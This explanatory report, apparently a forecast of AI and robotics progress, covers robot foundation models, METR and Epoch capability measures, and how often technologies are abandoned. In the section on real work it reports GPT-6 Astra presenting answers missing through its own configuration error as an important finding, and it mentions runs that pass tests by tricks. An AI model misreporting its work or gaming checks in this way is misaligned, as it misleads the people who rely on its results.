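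A lack of suitable training data may also limit progress. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, outlined an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that sensors able to record what a human hand feels don't yet exist. If so, more demonstrations of the present kind would never teach a robot a human sense of touch. The counterargument is that robots might not need one. Self-driving cars make up for the weaknesses of their cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and a robot hand could also combine several kinds of sensor.

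In tests on real robots, Physical Intelligence's practised model got twice as much done as the unpractised one on some tasks. Both used the same arms and grippers, so software was clearly a large part of what limited the robots. The grippers had two parallel jaws instead of fingers, so a robot evidently doesn't need a human-like hand to make espresso or peel a cucumber.

The T-shirt experiment supports Lee's view. Expert humans did not do much better than the software when they controlled the same arms, which suggests that the software was not the only problem. But the operators were new to those arms and might have improved with practice. Ai and colleagues describe the arms as generally harder to control remotely and less suited to precise grasps.

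Training data also matters, and its variety seems to matter more than its quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot recordings and another without a random 20%. The version without the most varied recordings did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

Software and data therefore probably limit what a robot can do in a demonstration of a few minutes more than hardware does. Hardware matters much more for whether the robot can do the same thing every day for years, at a price a factory would pay. The published tests provide little evidence on this. A 13-hour run is impressive for a research robot, but a factory arm is expected to last about 12 years.

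### Robots in paid work

Some robots with foundation models already work for customers. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes two of them. A robot from Weave Robotics ran autonomously 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners, a laundry. A robot from Ultra Robotics packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse with little human intervention.

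These are company figures that nobody outside has checked. In Physical Intelligence's post about its customers, one partner reports that success rates and speed have improved noticeably with each new model. It also says the latest one has reduced fatigue for its "remote intervention team", so people still step in often enough for fatigue to be an issue.

Humanoids have further to go. About 7,000 full-size ones were sold in 2025, but many were not yet doing productive work, so probably no more than a few thousand were in productive use.

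Lee argues that for most factory jobs, a machine simpler than a humanoid can already do 90% of the work at a lower cost, as long as a person carries the parts to it. He says a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. He would also want to see them become cheaper and easier to repair. Shipments did grow almost fourfold in a year, but most buyers wanted humanoids for entertainment, research or data collection, so the growth is weak evidence that they are worth their cost in a factory.

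Driverless taxis are the closest precedent for a robot that worked well in tests long before it was common. Lee says that about ten years ago, software from the American company Waymo already handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Waymo now has cars that work without a driver, and its growth depends more on building vehicles and getting permission to run them. Lee still expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless. He estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or more affordable robots.

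Reliable machines can spread slowly too. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Because the technology already worked, he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins held them back.

The comparison with taxis may be too pessimistic for robots that stay indoors. A mistake by a car at full speed can kill someone, so Waymo had to make its software extremely reliable before it could remove the driver. When a packing robot drops a parcel, its owner loses a few seconds and may need help from a remote operator. Companies can put such robots to work at 95% or 99% reliability and use the robots' mistakes as training data for the next model. A robot that cares for a frail person or carries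 boiling water will have to meet a standard much closer to the one for taxis.

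## How quickly is AI improving?

The best AI models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The top ECI score now rises by 14 to 15 points a year. A sharp slowdown would mean gains of less than about 7 points a year for two years, close to the pace of 2023. Even the highest-scoring models do worse at Epoch AI's own work than its employees.

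The other main measure is METR's time horizon. It is easier to picture than the ECI, but it can't currently show whether progress is slowing, because its tasks are too easy for the newest models.

### How METR measures the time horizon

If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

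1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates instead.
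3. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for tricks that earn a pass without doing the work.
4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve uses the logarithm of the task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the chance of success on a task of length t can be written as

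p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model would have a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because the people it hires start with no background. But the times for the hardest tasks may be too short, because they leave out failed attempts, and the people who failed might have needed the most time. These errors would distort the growth rate only if they affected long tasks differently from short ones.

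### How fast the time horizon has grown

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people around 110 minutes. For the best models, this task length, called the 50% time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The doubling time may have shortened. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts it at possibly four months in 2024. That figure is based on a single year of models, whereas the seven-month figure is based on about six years. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

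Over two years, the horizon becomes about 11 times longer if it doubles every seven months, 28 times longer if it doubles every five months, and 64 times longer if it doubles every four months.

All these figures come from software and research tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons were very different and much of that data is less robust. The evidence indicates how fast AI is improving at well-defined computer work, but it doesn't show that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do any job for a day.

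### Why recent time horizons are unreliable

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model succeeds at most of even the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them. For example, if a model succeeds at 75% of 16-hour tasks, the formula above gives a horizon of 48 hours with k = 1 but 144 hours with k = 0.5. A few successes or failures on the longest tasks could shift the estimate of k and change the estimated horizon by days.

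Longer tasks would fix this, but measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. For a 40-hour task, METR has to pay several professionals for a week each, and some of them will fail.

The series also has gaps. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. It says it has limited capacity and its chart is not a complete list of the most capable models. A few months without a new record could therefore just mean METR was testing something else.

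Changes in method are a smaller problem. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, it recalculated the horizons of 14 of 33 models, and most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The long upward trend doesn't depend on these changes, but they might affect an estimate of whether growth slowed during the past year.

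### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI is easier to update as models improve, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks without timing people on them. But scores are hard to compare when models have taken different tests. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* solves this with a technique from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model m on a benchmark b is

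1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50% on it. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the table of results.

When two benchmarks are equally difficult, a model's expected score rises faster on the one with the steeper slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the best models would make that jump in about a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

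The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

Epoch AI revised the method on 4 November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. It is a Bayesian model, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability, and the published score is the average of that range. It also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others.

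Epoch AI's revised method uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date or computing power, so it doesn't build in a steady rise that could hide a slowdown. But it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If benchmark developers fell behind, the best models would score above 90% on almost every benchmark and could drop out of the index. The index's top score would then stop rising even if AI kept improving.

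Critics also question whether each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

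This objection is serious for any claim that AI became "twice as capable". It is weaker for a comparison of two neighbouring periods, because many of the same benchmarks cover both. If the top score rose by 29 points in one period and by 5 in the next, a different reasonable scale would probably also show a slowdown. If it rose by 14 in the second period instead, the answer could depend on the scale.

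### The current rate and the threshold

Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

The scores of individual models give nearly the same rate. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 29 points, or nearly 15 a year. The scores may come from different editions of the index, so the rise could be off by about a point.

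A sharp slowdown starting now would mean that the top score rises less than half as much over the next two years as it would on the present trend. It would go from 166 in September 2026 to below roughly 180 in September 2028, instead of reaching 194.

Epoch AI estimates that AI progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. The rate since then has been 14 or 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of between 7 and 8. A return to the pace of 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, would be just too fast to count as a sharp slowdown.

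The ECI can also be translated roughly into time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. This table applies that ratio to two years of progress from September 2026:

| Pace | ECI points a year | Top score in September 2028 | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in task length over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since September 2024 | 14 | 194 | 4.3 months | 49 times |
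| Before April 2024 | about 7.5 | 181 | 8 months | 8 times |
| Limit for a sharp slowdown | about 7 | 180 | 8.6 months | 7 times |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 178 | 10 months | 5 times |

The ratio may no longer hold, and METR can't currently measure horizons long enough to check it. Still, the table shows that even with a sharp slowdown, AI systems could handle tasks up to about seven times as long after two years, which many users wouldn't consider slow.

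The last row also suggests one way progress could slow. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. If these methods stopped producing gains, progress could slow sharply, back to 6 points a year. However, the timing alone doesn't prove that these methods caused the acceleration.

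A narrow miss would be hard to judge because the scores are uncertain by several points. In Epoch AI's figures from before the November revision, the 90% interval ran from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and from 151.5 to 158.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A measured gain of 13 points might therefore not really be below the threshold, though there would be little doubt about a gain of 5.

A single score can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Progress in one field could stall for a year or two while gains elsewhere kept the overall score rising.

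### Benchmarks and real work

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark, but much paid work cannot be marked this way. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when the assessment covers all of the work, not just what an automatic test can check.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the difference with tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task to a model.

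When the models failed, it was often because of poor judgement. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

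The newer models didn't pass either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard for employees.

AI has still made some progress at office work. Epoch AI had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If testers remove each task that AI masters, the remaining ones will always look unsolved. Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier criteria. The tests support the narrower conclusion that a model with a record ECI score can't yet substitute for a researcher or designer at one small organisation.

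Scores on a larger test, the Remote Labor Index, are low but have risen quickly. The test consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months.

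Fable 5 has the highest score, but the evaluators could assess its work on only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to the model. It succeeded at about 35 of them, and would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. When the index launched, the best AI agent succeeded at about six projects.

Success at freelance work doesn't closely follow the ECI. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI, 4 points above GPT-5, but completed only 1.25% of the freelance projects. Some of these projects require professional design software, which current agents use badly and many benchmarks don't require.

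Neither test measures how much faster people work with AI. A flawed draft may still save time, depending on how long it takes to correct. Even if progress slowed sharply, AI could still take over many new tasks, because a model that narrowly fails an employer's standard needs only a small improvement to meet it.

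## How often do technologies disappear or get abandoned?

Widely used technologies almost never disappear worldwide. Companies and governments have abandoned valuable ones many times, but usually only in some countries or for a few decades. Both rates are hard to estimate because most of the evidence consists of famous examples. A small test using old mail-order catalogues gives a rough upper limit on the rate of disappearance, but there is no similar test for abandonment.

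### Kelly's claim and Krulwich's search

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that technologies, unlike biological species, don't go extinct. He means that somebody, somewhere, still makes each of them new. In *Immortal Technologies*, a post on his blog The Technium, he tested this on a page of farm tools from an 1898 catalogue of the American mail-order firm Montgomery Ward. He chose farm tools because he thought they would be harder to find today than lamps or hammers. He found every item on the page for sale new, including a hand-powered corn sheller.

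*Is technology immortal?* (Physics Today, 2011) describes the claim that people still make every tool humans have ever manufactured. The science journalist Robert Krulwich didn't believe this and bet against it. He suggested carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Stone Age hammers and six pages of farm tools from Montgomery Ward's 1895 catalogue as counterexamples, but all of them were still in production.

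Krulwich then asked the public for help. Discover's *From 8 tracks to grave torpedoes* reports 640 comments in reply. Suggestions included the grave torpedo, a 19th-century device that was supposed to blow up grave robbers, though Krulwich wondered whether it was a myth. He chose three finalists, and Kelly describes his own responses to them in *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct*.

The Roman corvus was a pivoting bridge with a spike on the underside. Sailors dropped it onto an enemy ship, and the spike held the ship in place while soldiers ran across. Kelly answered that people still make gangplanks for boats. This is a stretch, because a gangplank lets people walk across but won't hold an enemy ship in place.

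Ferrite memory cores are small magnetic rings that stored data in early computers and jukeboxes. Each ring's direction of magnetisation represented a 0 or a 1. Kelly found manufacturers still making ferrite cores, but not for computers. His case is stronger here because the material and the basic part survive. But Krulwich had asked about a way of storing data, and the ferrite rings used in phone chargers don't store data.

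Radium suppositories were radioactive sticks inserted into the rectum and sold as a tonic about a century ago. Kelly pointed to modern radioactive devices for treating the same part of the body. Doctors use those against cancer, so they share a physical principle with the old product but not its purpose. The quack remedy has apparently disappeared.

Krulwich conceded anyway. Kelly admits that whether the old and new versions are the same species of technology may be "a game of semantics", and on a strict reading Kelly probably lost all three.

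In *No Tool is Gone, Under the Sun* (2011), a MetaFilter forum discussion started by the user filthy light thief, one commenter objected that nobody could win against Kelly if he was free to redefine "technology". For example, Kelly excluded Greek fire, an incendiary weapon whose recipe is lost, from the contest because nobody can prove that people stopped making something if nobody knows what it was. That rule excludes some of the most obvious losses. In his earlier blog post, Kelly had named Greek fire and the quipu, the knotted strings that the Inca used for accounting, as possible exceptions, and had claimed only that there were "very few exceptions".

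He later found another candidate, a card-based filing system called Indecks, which as far as he could tell had gone extinct. A Long Now Foundation post discussing his account adds that finished technologies may survive while the cruder methods that led to them disappear without a record. For example, people still make fine stone arrowheads, but nobody practises the clumsy techniques that came before.

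### Products disappear more easily than categories

Much of the disagreement about how often technologies disappear comes from how narrowly people define a technology, since a specific product is more likely to vanish than the broader category it belongs to. Nobody makes or flies Concorde anymore, but air forces still use supersonic aircraft. Photographic film is also still made, although Kodachrome is not.

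"Robots" is a very broad category, so the end of the factory robot Baxter has no more bearing on the survival of robots than the end of Kodachrome had on the survival of film. Kelly's broad way of grouping technologies is closer to the right level for robots than Krulwich's stricter one, although it makes Kelly's answers about the corvus and the suppositories unconvincing. To show that robots could easily vanish, a critic would need a vanished category as broad as film or aircraft, and none of the finalists is nearly that broad.

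Kelly's test of survival is also very lenient, because a few hobbyists making new parts for steam cars are enough for steam cars to count as surviving. Robots would pass the same test even if only a few hundred remained, all built by enthusiasts.

The historian David Edgerton finds that older technology survives almost everywhere because it is easy to get and cheap to run, or because it suits local conditions. Places Journal's *Extinct*, an essay on vanished objects, draws on his book *The Shock of the Old* (2006), which traces the technologies people use rather than the ones they have just invented. His list of important technologies includes the rickshaw, the horse, the sewing machine, corrugated iron and the bicycle.

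A factory with a working robot arm has already paid for it, the staff know how to use it, and the parts it handles fit its gripper. A better machine would have to justify the cost of switching, and it would probably be another robot.

### Technologies that people gave up

Technologies can also lose ground while they are still valuable, which is a more common outcome and a more relevant one for anyone worried about a slowdown. The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and held back. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

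- Nuclear power, which some countries have banned or made very expensive to build.
- Geoengineering, here meaning deliberate cooling of the Earth, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works.

The table adds four well-known cases. AI Impacts lists two of them, airships and CFCs (ozone-destroying chemicals), as plausible examples that it has not investigated. The dollar amounts are its rough estimates.

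| Technology | Who stopped | Why | What they gave up | Has it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | Air France and British Airways, in 2003 | A fatal crash in 2000, high costs and too few passengers | Flights across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours | No supersonic airliner is in service |
| Passenger airships | Germany's Zeppelin company, after 1937 | The *Hindenburg* fire, then competition from aeroplanes | Ocean crossings in two or three days | Only for sightseeing |
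| Crewed Moon landings | The US government, after 1972 | High cost, and little political need after winning the race | Exploration by astronauts on the surface | Not yet, though the US and China plan landings |
| CFCs | Nearly all governments, under a treaty of 1987 | Damage to the ozone layer | Cheap, non-flammable coolants and spray-can gases | No, apart from some illegal production |
| Nuclear power | Some countries, such as Italy and Germany | Accidents, public opposition and costly rules | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | It never stopped worldwide, and Belgium dropped its planned exit in 2025 |
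| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups | Doubts about safety and a taboo on research | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Research grew after 2006, but large-scale use never began |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | Objections to infecting people on purpose | $1–10 trillion in the covid pandemic | They never stopped entirely |

These cases differ in how much value was lost. The end of Concorde was a loss mainly for wealthy travellers in a hurry, and according to Places Journal, its crash exposed a business that was already unsustainable. Airship passengers soon had much faster aeroplanes. Moon landings had scientific value but almost no paying customers, so when the US government lost interest, nobody else had a reason to continue.

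AI Impacts' cases involve larger sums, but none of those technologies disappeared. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 disease-causing organisms. France kept building nuclear plants while Italy banned them. Geoengineering had never been used. These cases show delay, slow growth and restraint in particular countries, so they are better evidence about slowdowns than about extinction.

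### Why people hold back

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from its three cases. Its author warns that he wrote with somewhat more confidence than he has, and that some of the lessons are very speculative.

Social norms can outweigh large financial incentives, especially when regulators enforce them. AI Impacts argues that if the drug company Pfizer had defied the rules and infected volunteers with covid, it would have risked a fine, its standing among doctors and even its ability to stay in business. But norms vary from country to country, which is one reason restraint is rarely worldwide.

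Scientists have the most influence while a technology is young, because politicians and the public look to them to judge what is acceptable. The research community may also be small enough for one respected person to sway it. For example, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and within two years the number of geoengineering papers had risen more than twentyfold.

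Accidents and scandals can shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts can't tell how much such events cause the opposition and how much they merely give opponents a good argument.

Regulators also have lopsided incentives. They get blamed if they approve something that turns out badly, but hardly anyone blames them for keeping a useful product off the market. A cautious regulator can therefore hold back benefits worth billions without being penalized.

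The mechanism with the clearest bearing on technical progress is the loss of practice. Many products become cheaper in a regular way as manufacturers make more of them. If C(1) is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the Nth is roughly

C(N) = C(1) × N^(−b)

where b measures how quickly the makers learn. Each doubling of N cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20%, three doublings, or eight times the output, bring the cost down to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half.

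Nuclear power seems to have followed such a curve until around 1970. According to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants and made small design experiments rare. Engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely, so nuclear power stayed expensive, which discouraged further building. Restrictions on use could also slow the improvement of robots that learn from their own work. A ban on using them in homes, for example, would cut off training data from homes.

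AI Impacts says one major reason to doubt its conclusions is that the benefits may never have been available to the people who held back. For example, cleaner air from nuclear power is good for everyone in a region, but an electricity company can't charge for it. If nobody could have collected the trillion dollars, turning it down took little restraint.

This doubt matters for robots because the companies that use them can easily capture the benefits. When a welding arm saves a car maker money, the car maker keeps the savings. A factory owner who gave up robots would bear the loss directly, unless every competitor had to give them up too.

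### Is restraint more common than it looks?

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology. His many examples include "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains were also abandoned. Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon.

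Maas thinks abandoned technologies are easy to miss. Weapons that were never built are remembered less than those that were, and records of them may be secret or may not exist. Some technologies were abandoned because they were unworkable, but Maas finds that others were abandoned because of political infighting, a treaty or concern about the risks. People tend to miss these other causes because they assume that somebody would have built any workable technology.

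His argument is convincing up to a point. If the failures to hold back are famous and the successes are obscure, a count of the successes based on memory will be too low. But he can't say by how much, and there is also a bias in the other direction, because someone collecting examples of restraint will include projects that engineers abandoned as hopeless.

Many of Maas's examples ended before the technology was in use. Abandoning a weapon at the design stage is much easier than taking a useful machine away from thousands of owners. Other examples were only delays. Electric cars were popular in the United States around 1900, lost out to petrol cars and returned a century later. Neural networks now underlie all the leading AI models, though Maas says they may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favoured a different approach to AI.

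Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Technologies that people gave up voluntarily often needed many years of work before they could make money, and a single institution often controlled them. AI and robots already make money, and many companies develop them.

### Why a list of cases gives no rate

We can't calculate an abandonment rate from these examples because nobody has a list of all the valuable technologies that people could have abandoned. The seven abandonments in the table above would be 10% of 70 comparable technologies, but only 0.1% of 7,000.

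The cases were also selected by their outcome. Concorde appears in books about vanished objects because it vanished, and such books leave out technologies that survived, such as the forklift. Krulwich's 640 comments have the same flaw, since he had asked for extinct technologies. Even if three of them had turned out to be truly extinct, that wouldn't mean that 3 in 640 technologies go extinct.

Maas's list of nuclear weapons programmes is an exception, because it includes both those that succeeded and those that ended. But it shows how often countries end their programmes, not how often technologies disappear. Most of the programmes ended, yet nuclear weapons still exist, because a technology disappears only if everyone gives it up.

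A fair estimate would start with a list made before anyone knew which items would last, then check what became of each one. The catalogue tests by Kelly and Krulwich come close to this, because Montgomery Ward's clerks chose the goods in 1895 without knowing which would still be on sale in 2011.

### What zero disappearances can prove

Krulwich found nothing extinct on his six pages. This doesn't prove that the rate of disappearance is zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare event. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has occurred in none of n cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n.

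The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each technology has the same chance p of disappearing, independently of the others. The chance that none of n technologies disappears is

(1 − p)^n

The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would have no disappearances.

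*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 100 operations without that complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

Krulwich doesn't seem to have published the number of items on his pages, but it is possible to estimate it. The bookseller Blackwell's says that a modern reprint of the 1895 catalogue shows some 25,000 items. A library record for the reprint, Montgomery Ward (1969), gives its length as 624 pages. That is about 40 items a page, or 240 on six pages, if the farm-tool pages were typical. The rule of three then gives

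3 / 240 = 1.25%

This limit covers the 116 years from 1895 to 2011. If the yearly risk was constant, it was at most about 0.011%, or roughly 0.05% (1 in 1,800) over five years.

The real limit should be higher, because the 240 items are not all independent technologies. A catalogue may list the same hoe in several sizes, and if people still make one size, they very probably make the others. If the six pages held only 40 distinct kinds of tool, the limit would rise to 7.5% over the whole period and about 0.3% over five years.

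The choice of catalogue probably made survival look more likely than it is. Montgomery Ward sold things that customers wanted, so failed inventions never got into the sample. Gas Engine Magazine's *Tools never die?* (2011) describes how two editors of a farm-equipment magazine tried to prove Kelly wrong. They found nothing extinct in the 1895 catalogue or in one from Sears Roebuck, but they quickly found four candidates in a guide to mystery farm tools sent in by puzzled readers, including a stump splitter that worked by explosion.

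Hand tools are also unusually easy to keep in production. One blacksmith can make a hoe, while a robot needs motors, gearboxes, sensors and chips from many suppliers. A MetaFilter commenter guessed that goods from a 1950 catalogue would be harder to find new than those from 1895, because electronics have changed so much faster. Searching for the 1950 goods would be a better test for robots, but no one seems to have tried it.

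*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the 95% upper limit in later calculations as if it were the likely rate. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed beforehand. With 240 items and no disappearances, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives an estimate of about 0.4%. Another common prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives about 0.2%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, yet one estimate is twice the other, and the upper limit of 1.25% is several times higher than either. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends building what is already known into the prior.

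Millions of robots are now in use, and no comparably broad category of technology is known to have vanished. The catalogue test is too weak to show whether the chance of robots disappearing within five years is 0.3% or far less, but it does not support an estimate of 5% or 10%.

### How robots differ from the abandoned cases

Only two airlines flew Concorde, and only one government landed people on the Moon, so a decision by a company or a government was enough to end either programme. Robots are less dependent on any one organisation because hundreds of companies make them and factories in many countries use them.

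Robots are much less likely to disappear if many countries use them and each decides separately whether to keep them. Suppose 30 countries used robots and each had a 75% chance of giving them up, which is implausibly high. The chance that all 30 would do so is 0.75^30, or about 0.02%. This calculation fails if the countries act together, so the main risk of robots disappearing would come from a worldwide agreement or a shock that hit every country at once.

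Robots also have many uses. Airships carried passengers on a few routes and had few other uses once travellers turned to aeroplanes. If hospitals stopped using surgical robots after a series of accidents, car plants would still need welding arms, and the accidents would give homeowners no reason to stop using robotic lawn mowers.

The strongest precedent for robots disappearing is CFCs, which also had many makers, many uses and customers all over the world before governments got rid of nearly all of them. Places Journal notes that extinction is most clear-cut when governments enforce it, and gives the incandescent light bulb as another example. In both cases, though, owners could switch to something that did the same job, such as another coolant or a more efficient lamp. People could take over some of the work that robots do, but in many factories this would cost much more. CFCs also damaged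 the ozone layer wherever they were released, so every country had a reason to want the others to stop using them, whereas a welding robot in one country doesn't harm other countries in this way.

Even with substitutes available, developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing CFCs, 23 years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A worldwide ban on robots that began at the end of 2026 would have to work more than four times as fast to remove nearly all of them by the end of 2031.

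## How often has progress in AI and robotics stalled before?

By the usual count, AI has gone through two "winters" since the field began in 1956, though some people count only one. An AI winter is a period of several years when funding and interest fall steeply. Two winters since 1956 implies about a 16% chance that another will begin within five years, but two events are too few for a precise estimate. AI kept improving through both winters, and the number of robots in use has kept growing even as well-known robot makers failed.

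### The cuts of the 1970s

*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) gives the conventional dates, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

Wildly optimistic predictions came before the first AI winter. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Programs of the time could solve puzzles and small artificial problems, but on real problems the number of possibilities to search grew far too quickly.

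Sponsors withdrew money from one part of AI research after another. In 1966 the scientific panel ALPAC published a damning review of machine translation, and American sponsors largely stopped funding it. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a single-layer perceptron could recognise, and most computer scientists lost interest in neural networks.

In 1973, Lighthill gave a harsh verdict on AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for Britain's Science Research Council. He was an eminent applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, and he offered what he called a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. After the review, the government ended its support for AI at most British universities.

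In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the military's research agency. A 1969 law required military research to have a direct military use, so DARPA began asking for practical results. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year on a five-year programme to make computers understand speech. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), one system came close to the programme's goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. DARPA managers thought the programme had failed and cancelled the planned second half.

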